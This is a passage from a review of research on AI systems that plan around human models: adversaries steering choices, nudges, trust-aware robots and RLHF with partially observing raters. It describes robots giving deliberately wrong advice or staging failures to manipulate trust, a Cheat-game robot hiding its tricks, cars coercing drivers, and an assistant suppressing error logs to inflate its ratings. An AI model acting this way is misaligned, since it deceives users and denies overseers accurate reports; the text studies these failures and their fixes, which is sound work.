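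The second task had 350 rounds. People had to press the space bar for one shape, which appeared in 90% of rounds, and do nothing for another. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it couldn't see how each person was responding. The researchers trained it on data from 770 people and tested it on 139 others, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but still spread them out enough that people didn't become alert to them.

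The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units of money and could send some or all of it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the trustee then chose how much of it to return, from none to all. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their human model on data from 232 people and used the model to train two artificial trustees. One aimed to earn as much as possible, and the other aimed to make both players' total earnings equal.

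The selfish trustee played against 209 people and the fair one against 155. The selfish trustee earned significantly more than either the fair trustee or one that repaid at random. It made large repayments early to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair trustee left a significantly smaller gap between the two players' earnings than either of the others did. For example, if someone invested 10 units, the fair trustee returned roughly a third of the resulting 30, which left each player with about 20.

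This is good evidence that an accurate human model doesn't by itself make a planner exploitative. Both trustees used the same predictions about how repayments affect trust, but they treated people differently because their objectives differed. The fair trustee also steered people, though its aim was to equalise earnings. When investments were too small for that, it made large early repayments to encourage bigger investments.

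The adversaries in the square task had the same objective, but they steered choices much less well against a model whose weaknesses they had not learned. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a simple learning program that keeps a running estimate of each square's reward. That adversary got the program to choose the target about 73% of the time, but managed only 58.1% against the model of real people. The adversary trained on the human model got 76.4% against that model and only 55.2% against the simple program.

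### Nudges that help people choose

A model of human error can also help someone make better decisions. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" for changes to how a choice is presented that influence people without forbidding any option or significantly changing their incentives. According to *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022), they add that a fully rational person would ignore a nudge, so by that standard nudges work only because people are not fully rational.

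In *Optimal nudging*, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) had a computer design nudges. They assumed that people weigh the benefit of thinking about a choice against the effort it takes, so making a fact easier to find makes people more likely to use it. Their program searched for the facts that would help most if made easier to find.

In one experiment, 150 people recruited online chose among six options, each worth one of three amounts of points depending on the colour of a ball drawn at random. Some of the amounts were hidden, and revealing one took up to four clicks, with a point deducted for each click. A program could remove six of the required clicks from each problem. People earned 89.66 points on average when the program chose which clicks to remove and 81.55 when the clicks were chosen at random. They also lost fewer points to clicking, 3.48 instead of 3.99. *Optimal Nudging for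 Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023) later found that computed nudges improved decisions more than ones designed by intuition.

In the 2020 experiment, the program knew the hidden amounts when it chose which ones to make cheap to reveal, so a low price could also be a hint, much like the shortened package list. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for what people might infer from a nudge. The clicks also had a visible price, whereas a real assistant would have to estimate the effort of thinking.

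Callaway and colleagues say their method could also maximise the chance that someone picks a particular option. The program would then make it easy to find facts that favour that option or count against its rivals. Every fact would be true, as with the health assistant that mentioned the stroke risk but not the cough. Unlike that assistant, the program would leave the other facts available to anyone who looked for them. The experiment didn't test this use, which would require changing only the objective, as with the two trustees.

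### When simplifying a choice bypasses the person

A useful check is to ask whether the simplification would still work if the person knew about it. The person choosing a flag would still score 3.93 if she knew that the summary leaves out how much the choice matters. By contrast, someone who knew how the adversary placed its rewards could start trying the other square at unexpected times. An investor who knew that the selfish trustee would return nothing in the last round would have no reason to invest in that round. The fair trustee would probably gain from announcing its aim, since an investor who believed the announcement could send all 20 units and expect to end the round with 30.

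But knowing about an influence isn't enough if the person can't do anything about it. The person with one product left on her screen may know what the assistant did and still have no choice to make. The robot that clears the desk without asking takes the decision away from its owner, even though it doesn't deceive her. A summary with a link to the manual avoids this problem because the user can read the details whenever she thinks the assistant has misjudged what she needs.

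Another approach is to let people choose how to simplify their own decisions. Reijula and Hertwig (2020) call this self-nudging and argue that it avoids concerns about paternalism and manipulation. Someone who asks an assistant to always show her summaries is self-nudging, as was the patient who asked not to hear about minor side effects. This works less well if the assistant decides which summaries to offer her, or if its objective rewards it more for some of her choices than for others.

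### If the assumed β is wrong

Each of these plans depends on an estimate of how reliable the person is. In the flag example, an assistant that assumes β = 1 shows the summary. If her β is actually 0.5, she scores 3.52 instead of the 3.71 she could have scored with the manual, a loss of 0.19. The opposite mistake, assuming 0.5 when her β is 1, loses only 0.07. Misjudging the stakes has the same effect, because halving every reward changes her choices just as halving β does.

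In the example of the papers on the desk, underestimating the human's rationality is a worse mistake than overestimating it, unless she is very unreliable. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the papers are rubbish and assumes β = 0.25, so it acts without asking. If she is in fact perfectly rational, the average score is 0.80 instead of the 1.60 it would get by waiting for her. If the robot instead assumes that she is perfectly rational but her β is really 0.25, it waits and loses only 0.02 compared with acting. That loss would rise to 0.40 if she chose at random, so overestimating her is not always safer.

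Callaway and colleagues suggest that even a very simplified model of how people decide may be enough to design helpful nudges. That may hold for small changes that leave all the options open. Relying on such a model to decide whether to ask someone at all is riskier, because the planner may never find out that it was wrong. If an assistant leaves only one product on the screen, the user will pick that one whatever her β is, so her choice can't show that the assistant underestimated her.

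## How have robots that plan around trust and adaptation treated people?

People form a view of how reliable a machine is as they work with it, and a planner can include that view in its model of them. The selfish trustee in the previous section relied on learned patterns of this kind when it built up trust and then cut its repayments. Other robots represent trust explicitly, as a number that rises and falls with their performance. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) showed in a simulation that whether such a robot gives good or bad advice can depend on how it predicts a person will act when her trust is low.

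Researchers compared two models of how a human reacts when she doesn't trust a robot. In the "disuse" model, she ignores its advice and follows her own judgement. In the "reverse psychology" model, she does the opposite of what it recommends.

### Advice about protective gear

The simulated human and robot search 15 sites in a town, any of which may contain a threat. At each site the robot goes in first, scans, and recommends whether she should put on heavy protective gear. The gear takes time to wear, but she may be hurt without it. Guo and colleagues combine lost time and injury into one cost, which works out as follows:

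| | She wears the gear | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

The robot's objective is to keep the total cost low, so its objective and hers both favor wearing the gear when a threat is likely and leaving it off otherwise.

Her trust is the probability that she follows the robot's advice. The model keeps running totals of good experiences, α, and bad ones, β, and trust is on average α / (α + β). Correct advice adds 10 to α, while wrong advice adds 20 to β, because failures affect trust more than successes do. If α starts at 50 and β at 100, trust starts at 0.33. One correct recommendation raises it to 0.38 (60/160), and one wrong recommendation lowers it to 0.29 (50/170).

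Suppose that trust is 0.33 and the robot is sure there is a threat. The human has only an intelligence report that puts the chance at 50%, so if she uses her own judgement, she wears the gear half the time. Her chance of wearing it is then:

| | Robot recommends the gear | Robot recommends no gear |
|---|---|---|
| Disuse | 67% | 33% |
| Reverse psychology | 33% | 67% |

Bad advice makes the person less safe under the disuse model, but under the reverse-psychology model it doubles the chance that she protects herself. It also lowers her trust, which makes her more likely to do the opposite of the next piece of bad advice. If her trust falls to 0.2, she does the opposite of what the robot says 80% of the time, so the robot can steer her as easily as someone whose trust is 0.8.

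The robot therefore has a reason to seek distrust. If α and β are both 100, a correct recommendation raises trust from 0.50 to 0.52, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.45, so failing makes her predictable faster. Guo and colleagues found that the best plan sometimes included bad advice even when trust was slightly above one half.

When trust started at 0.33 and the robot was accurate, trust fell to 0.22 on average. The robot's best guess about a threat is right about three times in four in this task. If it advised against that guess at every site, trust would end at about 0.21, so it must have done so at almost every site. The human often ends up right about the threat, but she acts as though the robot's sensors were poor even though they are accurate.

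The disuse assumption removed this behaviour in some versions of the task but not all. When Guo and colleagues had the robot plan as if the intelligence report were more accurate than its own scan, low trust became more valuable again, because it led the person to rely on the report.

### Paying for accurate advice

To correct the manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a "trust-seeking" bonus to the robot's objective. The robot gets it whenever its recommendation matches what is at the site. These are the averages over 10,000 runs with initial trust of 0.33 and an accurate robot (scores closer to zero are better):

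| Robot's assumption | Bonus | Final trust | Score if people do the opposite | Score if people use their own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | No | 0.22 | −768 | −809 |
| Reverse psychology | Yes | 0.35 | −833 | −763 |
| Disuse | No | 0.48 | −878 | −711 |

If people really do the opposite of what the robot advises, the bonus raises trust but worsens the team's score by 65 points. If they use their own judgement, the bonus improves the score by 46 points, because the robot was giving bad advice to people who sometimes followed it. Changing the robot's model of people helps more in that second case. A robot that wrongly assumes people do the opposite (reverse psychology) scores −809, while one that correctly assumes they use their own judgement (disuse) scores −711 without any bonus.

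By these averages, it is better to assume disuse unless more than about 47% of people would do the opposite of the advice. The bonus doesn't give the best average score for any mix of people, so the case for it depends on the value of trust itself. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology, but their study had no human participants, so it can't show how common the reaction is.

The bonus also stops working near the end of the mission. It is worth about 30 points at the first site and 0.04 at the last. If trust is 0.35 and the robot is sure of a threat at the last site, bad advice lowers the expected loss by 14.7 points, far more than the bonus the robot gives up. Guo and colleagues explain that the robot has few interactions left in which it could benefit from trust. But the size of the bonus is a design choice, and a constant bonus of 15 points would have kept the advice honest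 in this example.

### Easy objects first

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues learned from real people how trust changes. They first published the method in 2018 and later extended it to robots that can fail.

A person and a robot arm clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object herself. The team scores 1 for each bottle the robot moves, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If the robot drops the object, the team scores 0 for a bottle, −4 for the can and −9 for the glass. If the person steps in, the team scores 0 for that object.

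Among 222 online participants, trust rose when the robot succeeded. People stepped in most often for the glass, particularly if they didn't trust the robot. The planner's best response was to leave the glass until last and start with the bottles, which people let it move even when their trust was low. A comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass.

In an online test with 201 people, teams with the trust-based robot scored significantly higher. People stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. In a test with 20 people and a real arm, they stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. Average trust changed in a similar way with both robots, so the benefit came mainly from the trust-based robot attempting the risky objects after trust had risen.

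The robot never failed in these tests, so it influenced people by giving them accurate evidence of what it could do. But the planner built trust because trust was useful, and it could also build trust in an unreliable robot. Chen and colleagues also found that early successes raised trust more than later ones. When they added this effect to the model, the robot moved the can second instead of fourth.

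### Failing on purpose

In a later simulation, Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass, allowed it to fail deliberately, and lowered the reward for a bottle to 0.3. Letting the robot try to move the glass would score 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9, or −7.8, on average, so the human-robot team does much better if the human takes the glass herself.

In the best plan, the robot started with the can to test how much the human trusted it. If she let the robot take the can, it inferred that she trusted it too much and failed with the bottles on purpose, so that she would step in when it reached for the glass. If she stepped in for the can, the robot had no need to lower her trust and went on to the glass.

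Chen and colleagues compared a robot that maximised the team's score with one that maximised trust. The trust-maximising robot reached for the glass first. The person's initial trust was fairly low, so they would probably step in and never see the robot fail. Hiding what it was bad at was the robot's best way to maximise trust. Its average score over 10,000 runs was −1.67, compared with −1.33 for the other robot. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it shows that maximising trust can hurt performance.

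The deliberate failures also mislead the human, by giving her false evidence about the bottles so that she will make a better decision about the glass. Chen and colleagues point out that their arm can't talk, and that people may ignore a warning once a machine has worked well for a long time, as some Tesla drivers do. So a warning might not be enough, but a robot that can give one could try it before staging a failure.

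The plan also depends on Chen and colleagues' stated assumption that people won't expect the robot to deceive them on purpose. These people resemble Losey and Sadigh's trusting human in this respect. Someone who knew the robot staged failures would have less reason to step in after seeing a failure, even a real one.

### Bad advice that no one discovers

A planner rewarded for keeping trust may also learn to deceive people when they can't find out. Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, simulated a version of Cheat, a card game in which players discard cards face down and may lie about them. After an opponent discards, a human decides whether to challenge him, with advice from a robot on her team. The robot knows whether the opponent is cheating, but she doesn't know that it knows.

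When her trust is low, she tends to do the opposite of what the robot says, so it can get the right decision by giving the wrong advice. Whether she finds out depends on the opponent:

- If he is cheating, the robot says he is honest. She challenges him, sees the cards and learns that the advice was wrong.
- If he is honest, the robot says he is cheating. She doesn't challenge him, the cards stay face down and she never finds out.

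Yu and colleagues trained robots with three different objectives and counted how often this trick succeeded when trust was low. The table also shows how often the human judged the opponent correctly:

| Robot's objective | Tricks exposed | Tricks hidden | Correct when trust is low | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's score | 3,484 | 454 | 73% | 74% |
| Team's score and trust | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% | 68% |
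| Team's score, and trust only when it is low (ToP-ToM) | 192 | 1,468 | 42% | 63% |
| None (random advice) | – | – | 53% | 61% |

The ToP-ToM robot used the trick less often overall than the robot that pursued only the team's score, 1,660 times compared with 3,938, and Yu and colleagues conclude that ToP-ToM balances trust and performance well. But hidden tricks more than tripled, so much of what the robot learned was to avoid getting caught. When trust was low, the human also made worse decisions than she would have with random advice.

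The bonus in *ToP-ToM* depends on the human's trust, so it doesn't penalize deception that the human doesn't notice. The bonus that Guo and colleagues used has an advantage because it depends on whether the advice was correct. A designer who can check the advice against the facts should therefore reward accuracy rather than trust.

Both simulations also leave out how people react when they catch a robot deceiving them. Yu and colleagues warn that trust will then collapse, but their model treats an exposed trick as an ordinary mistake. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their model of trust mainly covers ability and should also cover integrity and benevolence. The simulated human may think the robot is bad at its job, but she never suspects it of giving bad advice on purpose. A real person who suspected this might stop listening to the robot altogether.

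### Cars that plan around a driver's response

Robots can also influence people physically without representing trust. In a poster on *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry, Dragan and colleagues contrast two plans for changing lanes. A car that treats a human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while one that expects her to respond merges in front and relies on her to brake.

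The planner also influenced drivers in other ways. It had the car block two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and back up slightly at an intersection to get the driver to go first. The planner found these moves by searching for actions whose predicted responses scored well; no one had programmed them as signals. A user study suggested that the car could get the intended responses from real people.

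None of these moves requires the driver to believe anything false. Backing up accurately signals that the car is giving way, and she can see that two lanes are blocked. Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation from coercion, and under their distinction, cutting in front of a driver who knows what the car is doing and would rather not brake is closer to coercion.

A car can also learn about a driver by influencing her. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that acted in ways that would reveal a driver's style or how attentive she was, for instance by inching forward at an intersection to see whether it could go. This worked significantly better than only watching her. The cluster assistant's false display also provoked an informative choice, but the car does this with a real movement and doesn't have to show the driver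 anything untrue.

### Whether the influence lasts

The drivers described in the first section, who gradually stopped yielding to the car, had adapted to its behaviour. To guard against the possibility that people were just getting better at driving the simulator, Sagheb and colleagues had them practise without the other car until they consistently reached expert-level scores. The evidence from their drone study is weaker. The ordinary drone backed up for people somewhat longer in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with only 11 participants.

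Aronson and Short (2024) found similar adaptation when people control a robot that is supposed to help them. Participants noticed when the assistance changed and adjusted their steering to get better scores. In a second study, held in a public space, people succeeded in using a robot to pick up a cup even though the assistance directed it towards the wrong goals. In both studies, people could see the effects of their own steering, which makes unhelpful influence easier to detect than in the card game.

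But people's ability to adapt protects them less if the planner accounts for it. Some robots, like the air hockey robot, learn how a partner changes between encounters. Sagheb and colleagues argue that these methods assume a fixed pattern of change. Their own planner keeps separate, uncertain estimates of how a driver behaves now and how her behaviour changes with experience, and it updates both as it observes her. A move that slows her down now may therefore score badly if it teaches her to avoid the car in later encounters.

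Researchers compared a car using this planner with two other cars in tests with 20 people, who drove with a steering wheel. One of the other cars planned with a fixed model of the human, and the second did the same but added random variation to its movements. Each person encountered each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The objective for all three cars was to slow the human down without a collision.

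All three cars slowed people at first, but only the car with the changing human model kept slowing them. People made significantly less progress against it in both settings. At the intersection it also had fewer collisions than the other two, while on the highway it had about as many as the car with random variation. People found it harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their behaviour more.

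This is better evidence about the human model than the drone study, in which the researchers directly rewarded the robot for keeping people unsure of its goal. The car had no such reward and became less predictable because it was planning around people who learn. Random movements didn't have the same effect. However, the car slowed people only because that was its objective, which didn't reward the car's own progress along the road. The encounters also followed one another immediately, so the study can't show what would happen over months of driving.

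Unpredictability may also make people less willing to share the road with such a car. In the 2026 driving study by Mun and colleagues, the unpredictable car got people to yield but received low trust ratings. Sagheb and colleagues didn't ask their drivers about trust.

A planner can also help people by using a model of how they learn. For example, Tian and colleagues built a robot arm that used such a model to correct people's mistaken ideas about how it moves.

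### Limiting the influence

Adding the courtesy penalty from the first section to a car's objective can also limit how the car uses its predictions. In the slip-road example with β = 5, merging scored about 9.7 and waiting scored 0. Suppose merging leaves the driver 2 points worse off than waiting. If the penalty equals her loss, merging still scores about 7.7, so the car merges. The designer would have to set the penalty at nearly five times her loss to make the car wait.

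A courtesy penalty discourages the car from inconveniencing people without forbidding it, and the designer has to decide how large the penalty should be. The car also has to estimate a person's loss correctly, using the same kind of human model that it uses to influence them. The penalty doesn't cover false beliefs that leave the person no worse off. In Losey and Sadigh's table-pushing simulation, the human's cost fell when the robot pulled the table backwards, so a courtesy penalty would have given the robot no reason to stop.

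Other methods restrict influence to what is physically safe. Sagheb and colleagues describe several that use a zero-sum game to train robots to steer people towards safer outcomes, including a 2025 method by Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy. Like the reachability methods discussed earlier, these can rule out collisions but still leave room for manipulation. A car could keep drivers unsure of what it will do at every intersection and still meet the safety requirement, as long as it never put them at risk of a crash.

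## What human model is built into training on human feedback, and how can it reward deception?

The robots in the previous section used a human model to predict how people would respond to them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses one to infer people's preferences from their ratings. The trained system doesn't need a human model of its own. But if the human model used in training is wrong, the system learns the wrong objective, and the best way to pursue that objective may be to make its work look better than it is.

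### How RLHF turns choices into rewards

The method comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano and colleagues. As *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes it, developers repeat four steps:

1. The system acts, at first at random, and the developers store short segments of what it does.
2. A rater looks at two segments and says which she prefers. She can also call them equal or say that she can't compare them.
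3. The developers fit a reward model, a program that scores segments, so that its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system to earn higher scores from the reward model.

For a chatbot, the segments might be two answers to the same question. To fit the reward model, developers need a formula that connects scores to choices, and Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, still give the Bradley-Terry model as the usual example:

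P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × G(A)) / (exp(β × G(A)) + exp(β × G(B)))

G(A) is the total reward in segment A. The formula is the noisy-rational one with two options. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

RLHF infers values from choices, whereas the planners in earlier sections started with a person's values and predicted her choices. If β is 1 and raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, A must be worth 1 point more than B. At 90%, the gap must be about 2.2 points. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that enough comparisons determine the total reward of every segment, except for a constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

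But the formula uses the value of what actually happened, so it assumes that the rater sees everything that matters. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which this assumption failed. Raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they gave good ratings to the wrong behaviour.

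### Learning what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns when a rater sees only partial observations of events, such as a log file. She uses these to form a belief about what happened, assigning a probability to each possible sequence of events. She compares two logs by their expected reward under that belief, with noisy-rational errors.

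If the developers use the standard formula anyway, the reward model learns this average (the "apparent score") instead of the true reward. Reinforcement learning then selects the policy with the highest apparent score, regardless of its true reward. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on people's choices without a separate reward model.

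They measure the rater's mistakes with two numbers. The overestimation error is how far the apparent score exceeds the true score, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is how far it falls short, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging each error over everything a policy might do gives two ways for a policy to go wrong, compared with the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent score.
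- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true score.

Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. Her adviser learns more about that work, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

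Their main theorem (Theorem 4.5) covers cases where what happens fully determines the observations. If RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest apparent score, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof starts from the fact that a rater can't both overestimate and underestimate the same sequence of events. The overestimation error minus the underestimation error therefore always equals the apparent score minus the true score, both for a single sequence and for a policy's averages. The selected policy has a higher apparent score and a lower true score than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation together with a higher apparent score is deceptive inflation, and less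 underestimation together with a lower true score is overjustification.

The theorem doesn't specify how large either effect will be. Deceptive inflation also doesn't require intention, unlike deception under the causal definition in the first section. A system could show deceptive inflation without representing the rater's beliefs, because training favours whatever behaviour earned good ratings.

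### Hiding a failed installation

In the main example, an assistant installs Nvidia's drivers and may then try to install CUDA. It can hide errors by adding an instruction to its command that suppresses error messages but not success messages. The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points if the error appears in the log and 5 + r if the assistant hides it, where r is how much the rater minds the hiding.

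A log that mentions only the drivers is ambiguous. The assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. The rater's suspicion is the probability she gives to a hidden failure when she sees such a log. The scores below are for r = 1:

| Chance that CUDA installs | After installing the drivers, the assistant | True score | Apparent score, 50% suspicion | Apparent score, 90% suspicion |
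|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Tries CUDA with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Tries CUDA and hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, the assistant should try to install it with normal logging. But if the rater's suspicion is also 50%, hiding errors has the highest apparent score, so RLHF selects that policy instead. This is deceptive inflation, and the rater overestimates the policy's score by 1.5 points on average. At 90% suspicion, normal logging has the highest apparent score, so RLHF correctly selects it.

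The AI gains by hiding a failure when the ambiguous log looks better to her than a visible error. She values the ambiguous log at 1 − suspicion × (5 + r), and drivers followed by a visible error at −4. The AI therefore gains by hiding if her suspicion is below 5 / (5 + r), which is about 83% when r is 1. The more she minds hidden errors, the higher r is and the less suspicion she needs to discourage them. The threshold is 50% at r = 5 and 20% at r = 20.

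### When suspicion rewards waste

More suspicion doesn't help when CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The assistant should then stop after installing the drivers, but a rater with 90% suspicion mistakes stopping for a hidden failure. RLHF therefore selects the policy that tries to install CUDA with normal logging, which has a true score of −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping. This is overjustification, because the assistant makes an attempt that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding anything. At 50% suspicion, RLHF selects hiding, which is even worse.

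Lang and colleagues show that no level of suspicion leads to the right policy if CUDA's chance of installing is above zero but below one third. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log. Trying to install CUDA and hiding errors produces the same log after a failure but sometimes produces a success message, so it always appears to score higher than stopping.

In another example, an assistant installs the programming language Python and then may install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The normal log contains only errors, so if NumPy doesn't appear in it, the assistant either installed it successfully or never tried. A detailed log would show which happened, but the rater dislikes reading it, which lowers the score of a successful installation by r.

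Suppose NumPy has a 50% chance of installing and r is 1. The best policy is to try installing it with normal logging, but RLHF never selects this policy, whatever the rater believes. If she thinks there is more than a 30% chance that NumPy was installed when the log doesn't mention it, not trying gets the highest apparent score, and the assistant gets credit for work it hasn't done. If she thinks the chance is below 30%, RLHF selects the detailed log.

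By contrast, the assistant in Emmons and colleagues' logging example shared the user's true reward, so it did best by letting her see its failures.

### A rater who knows the policy

In these examples, the rater interprets an ambiguous log the same way whichever policy produced it. Suppose instead she knows the policy. If the assistant hides errors, she knows a log that mentions only the drivers means a failure was hidden, so the apparent score of hiding falls to its true score. If the assistant always stops after the drivers, she knows nothing went wrong, so the apparent score of stopping rises to 1. RLHF would then favor the correct policy in both halves of the CUDA table.

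Lang and colleagues prove this in general for a rater who knows the policy and how the environment works, and who updates her beliefs perfectly. Like the judge in the prosecutor example, she can be wrong about a particular case, but her errors cancel out on average. She could even rate a policy correctly without seeing any logs, by calculating its expected reward.

Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. Developers might be able to warn raters that an assistant sometimes hides errors, but a general warning is much less useful than knowing the policy. In the CUDA example, the warning might just raise a rater's suspicion from 50% to 90%, which would help if CUDA is worth trying but otherwise lead to waste.

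### Correcting for what the rater couldn't see

Developers could also keep the rater's limited view and change the formula. The corrected version predicts her choices from the average reward under her belief. Training then looks for true rewards that, combined with that belief, would explain the choices she made. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four cases where standard RLHF fails, all with r = 1:

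| Case | Rater's belief | Standard RLHF | Corrected RLHF | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance | 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% chance | 90% suspicion | Tries CUDA with normal logging | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% chance | 90% trust that it is installed | Doesn't try NumPy | Normal logging | Normal logging |
| NumPy, 50% chance | 10% trust that it is installed | Detailed log | Normal logging | Normal logging |

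The corrected method found the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the fourth because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. The rater's choices therefore depend only on the average value she puts on the two kinds of success. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely. A reward model that adds 20 points to success with errors suppressed, and subtracts 20 from success with normal logging, will predict the same choices as her true values would. But it rewards hiding errors, and further ratings cannot rule it out.

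Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty "ambiguity." The case where CUDA has a 10% chance of installing also has ambiguity, and they attribute the correct result there to luck. The NumPy cases have no ambiguity, so they are better evidence for the method. Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned rewards. But where ambiguity remains, some reward functions that fit the ratings perfectly lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

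### Why ratings alone can't separate values from mistakes

The correction works only if the developers already know what the rater believes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that developers can't learn both her beliefs and her values from her ratings without further assumptions.

Suppose a rater prefers a log that mentions only the drivers to one that shows a CUDA error. Her choice could mean that she dislikes failures and thinks nothing failed, or that she knows the assistant hid an error and is pleased about it.

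Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a decision rule, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour if we choose a suitable decision rule. For example, the rule could ignore her wants and list what she does. Observing her in more situations doesn't help us work out what she wants, because the result holds even if we know what she would do in every situation.

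Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations of human behaviour are absurd:

- She wants nothing and acts as she does regardless.
- She wants exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always gets it wrong.

They also argue that any sensible account of a person has a reversed version that is about as simple, in which she has the opposite values and pursues them in the opposite way. Choosing the simplest account therefore isn't enough to determine even whether she likes or dislikes something. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the programming language used to write it.

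Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a designer has to add assumptions about people that observation can't supply. The noisy-rational formula is one such assumption, and so is any model of what a rater believes. Learning what people want may still be possible. The two researchers point out that people often agree when they judge each other to be irrational, so people must share some assumptions that a designer could use.

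The same problem affects attempts to detect manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine may be manipulating someone if it pushes her into situations where her choices serve her own values poorly. To apply this test, a designer would first need to separate her values from her mistakes.

### Modelling beliefs as features

Even with the right assumptions, nobody could write down a rater's probability for every sequence of events inside a computer. Lang and Forré suggest modelling her beliefs in terms of features instead, such as whether the hand grasped the ball or how long it took. Her rating of a video is then a sum over the features, where each term is how strongly she believes the feature is present times how much she likes it.

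Suppose the developers know that the rater thought the robot hand had grasped the ball. They can then credit her good rating to grasping, not to holding the hand in front of the ball. She can be wrong about what happened without distorting the training, as long as the developers know what she believed.

This works only if her beliefs vary enough to separate the features. If every video in which she believes the hand grasped the ball also looks quick to her, her ratings can't show how much she values the grasp and how much she values speed. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she believed she saw.

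The developers don't need to know the rater's exact list of features. A longer list will do if a fixed set of weights converts it into hers in a way that matches her beliefs. Lang and Forré propose getting such a list from the internal workings of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots, but they haven't tested this. The features would also have to show whether the hand grasped the ball, which the rater couldn't tell from the video.

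Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that hand-specified belief models don't carry over to the open-ended tasks AI agents do. They instead trained a second model to look for deception in the full record of an agent's actions, which reduced deception in small language models.

### Tests with people and language models

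Lang and colleagues' experiments used a simulated rater and only 28 possible comparisons. The results confirm the calculations but can't show how well a correction would work with real raters, whose beliefs developers would have to estimate.

Some evidence suggests that raters' beliefs affect their ratings. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, the car drove faster in one video and more cautiously in the other, always legally. Beforehand, one group saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither.

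The analysis covered 138 people and included only the answers they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving significantly more than those who had seen the car drive well, though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video. The study doesn't test Lang and colleagues' model directly, because the beliefs involved were about what the car could do, not about hidden parts of the videos. But it shows that ratings can depend on more than what happens in the segments, contrary to the standard formula.

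Another approach is to give raters more information before they rate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained language models to give shopping advice, using a larger language model as the rater. When the rater scored the advice immediately, its satisfaction ratings rose during training while the advice became less useful. Showing the rater a simulated outcome of the purchase first greatly reduced this gap between ratings and usefulness. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because the adviser can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating how good a product is.

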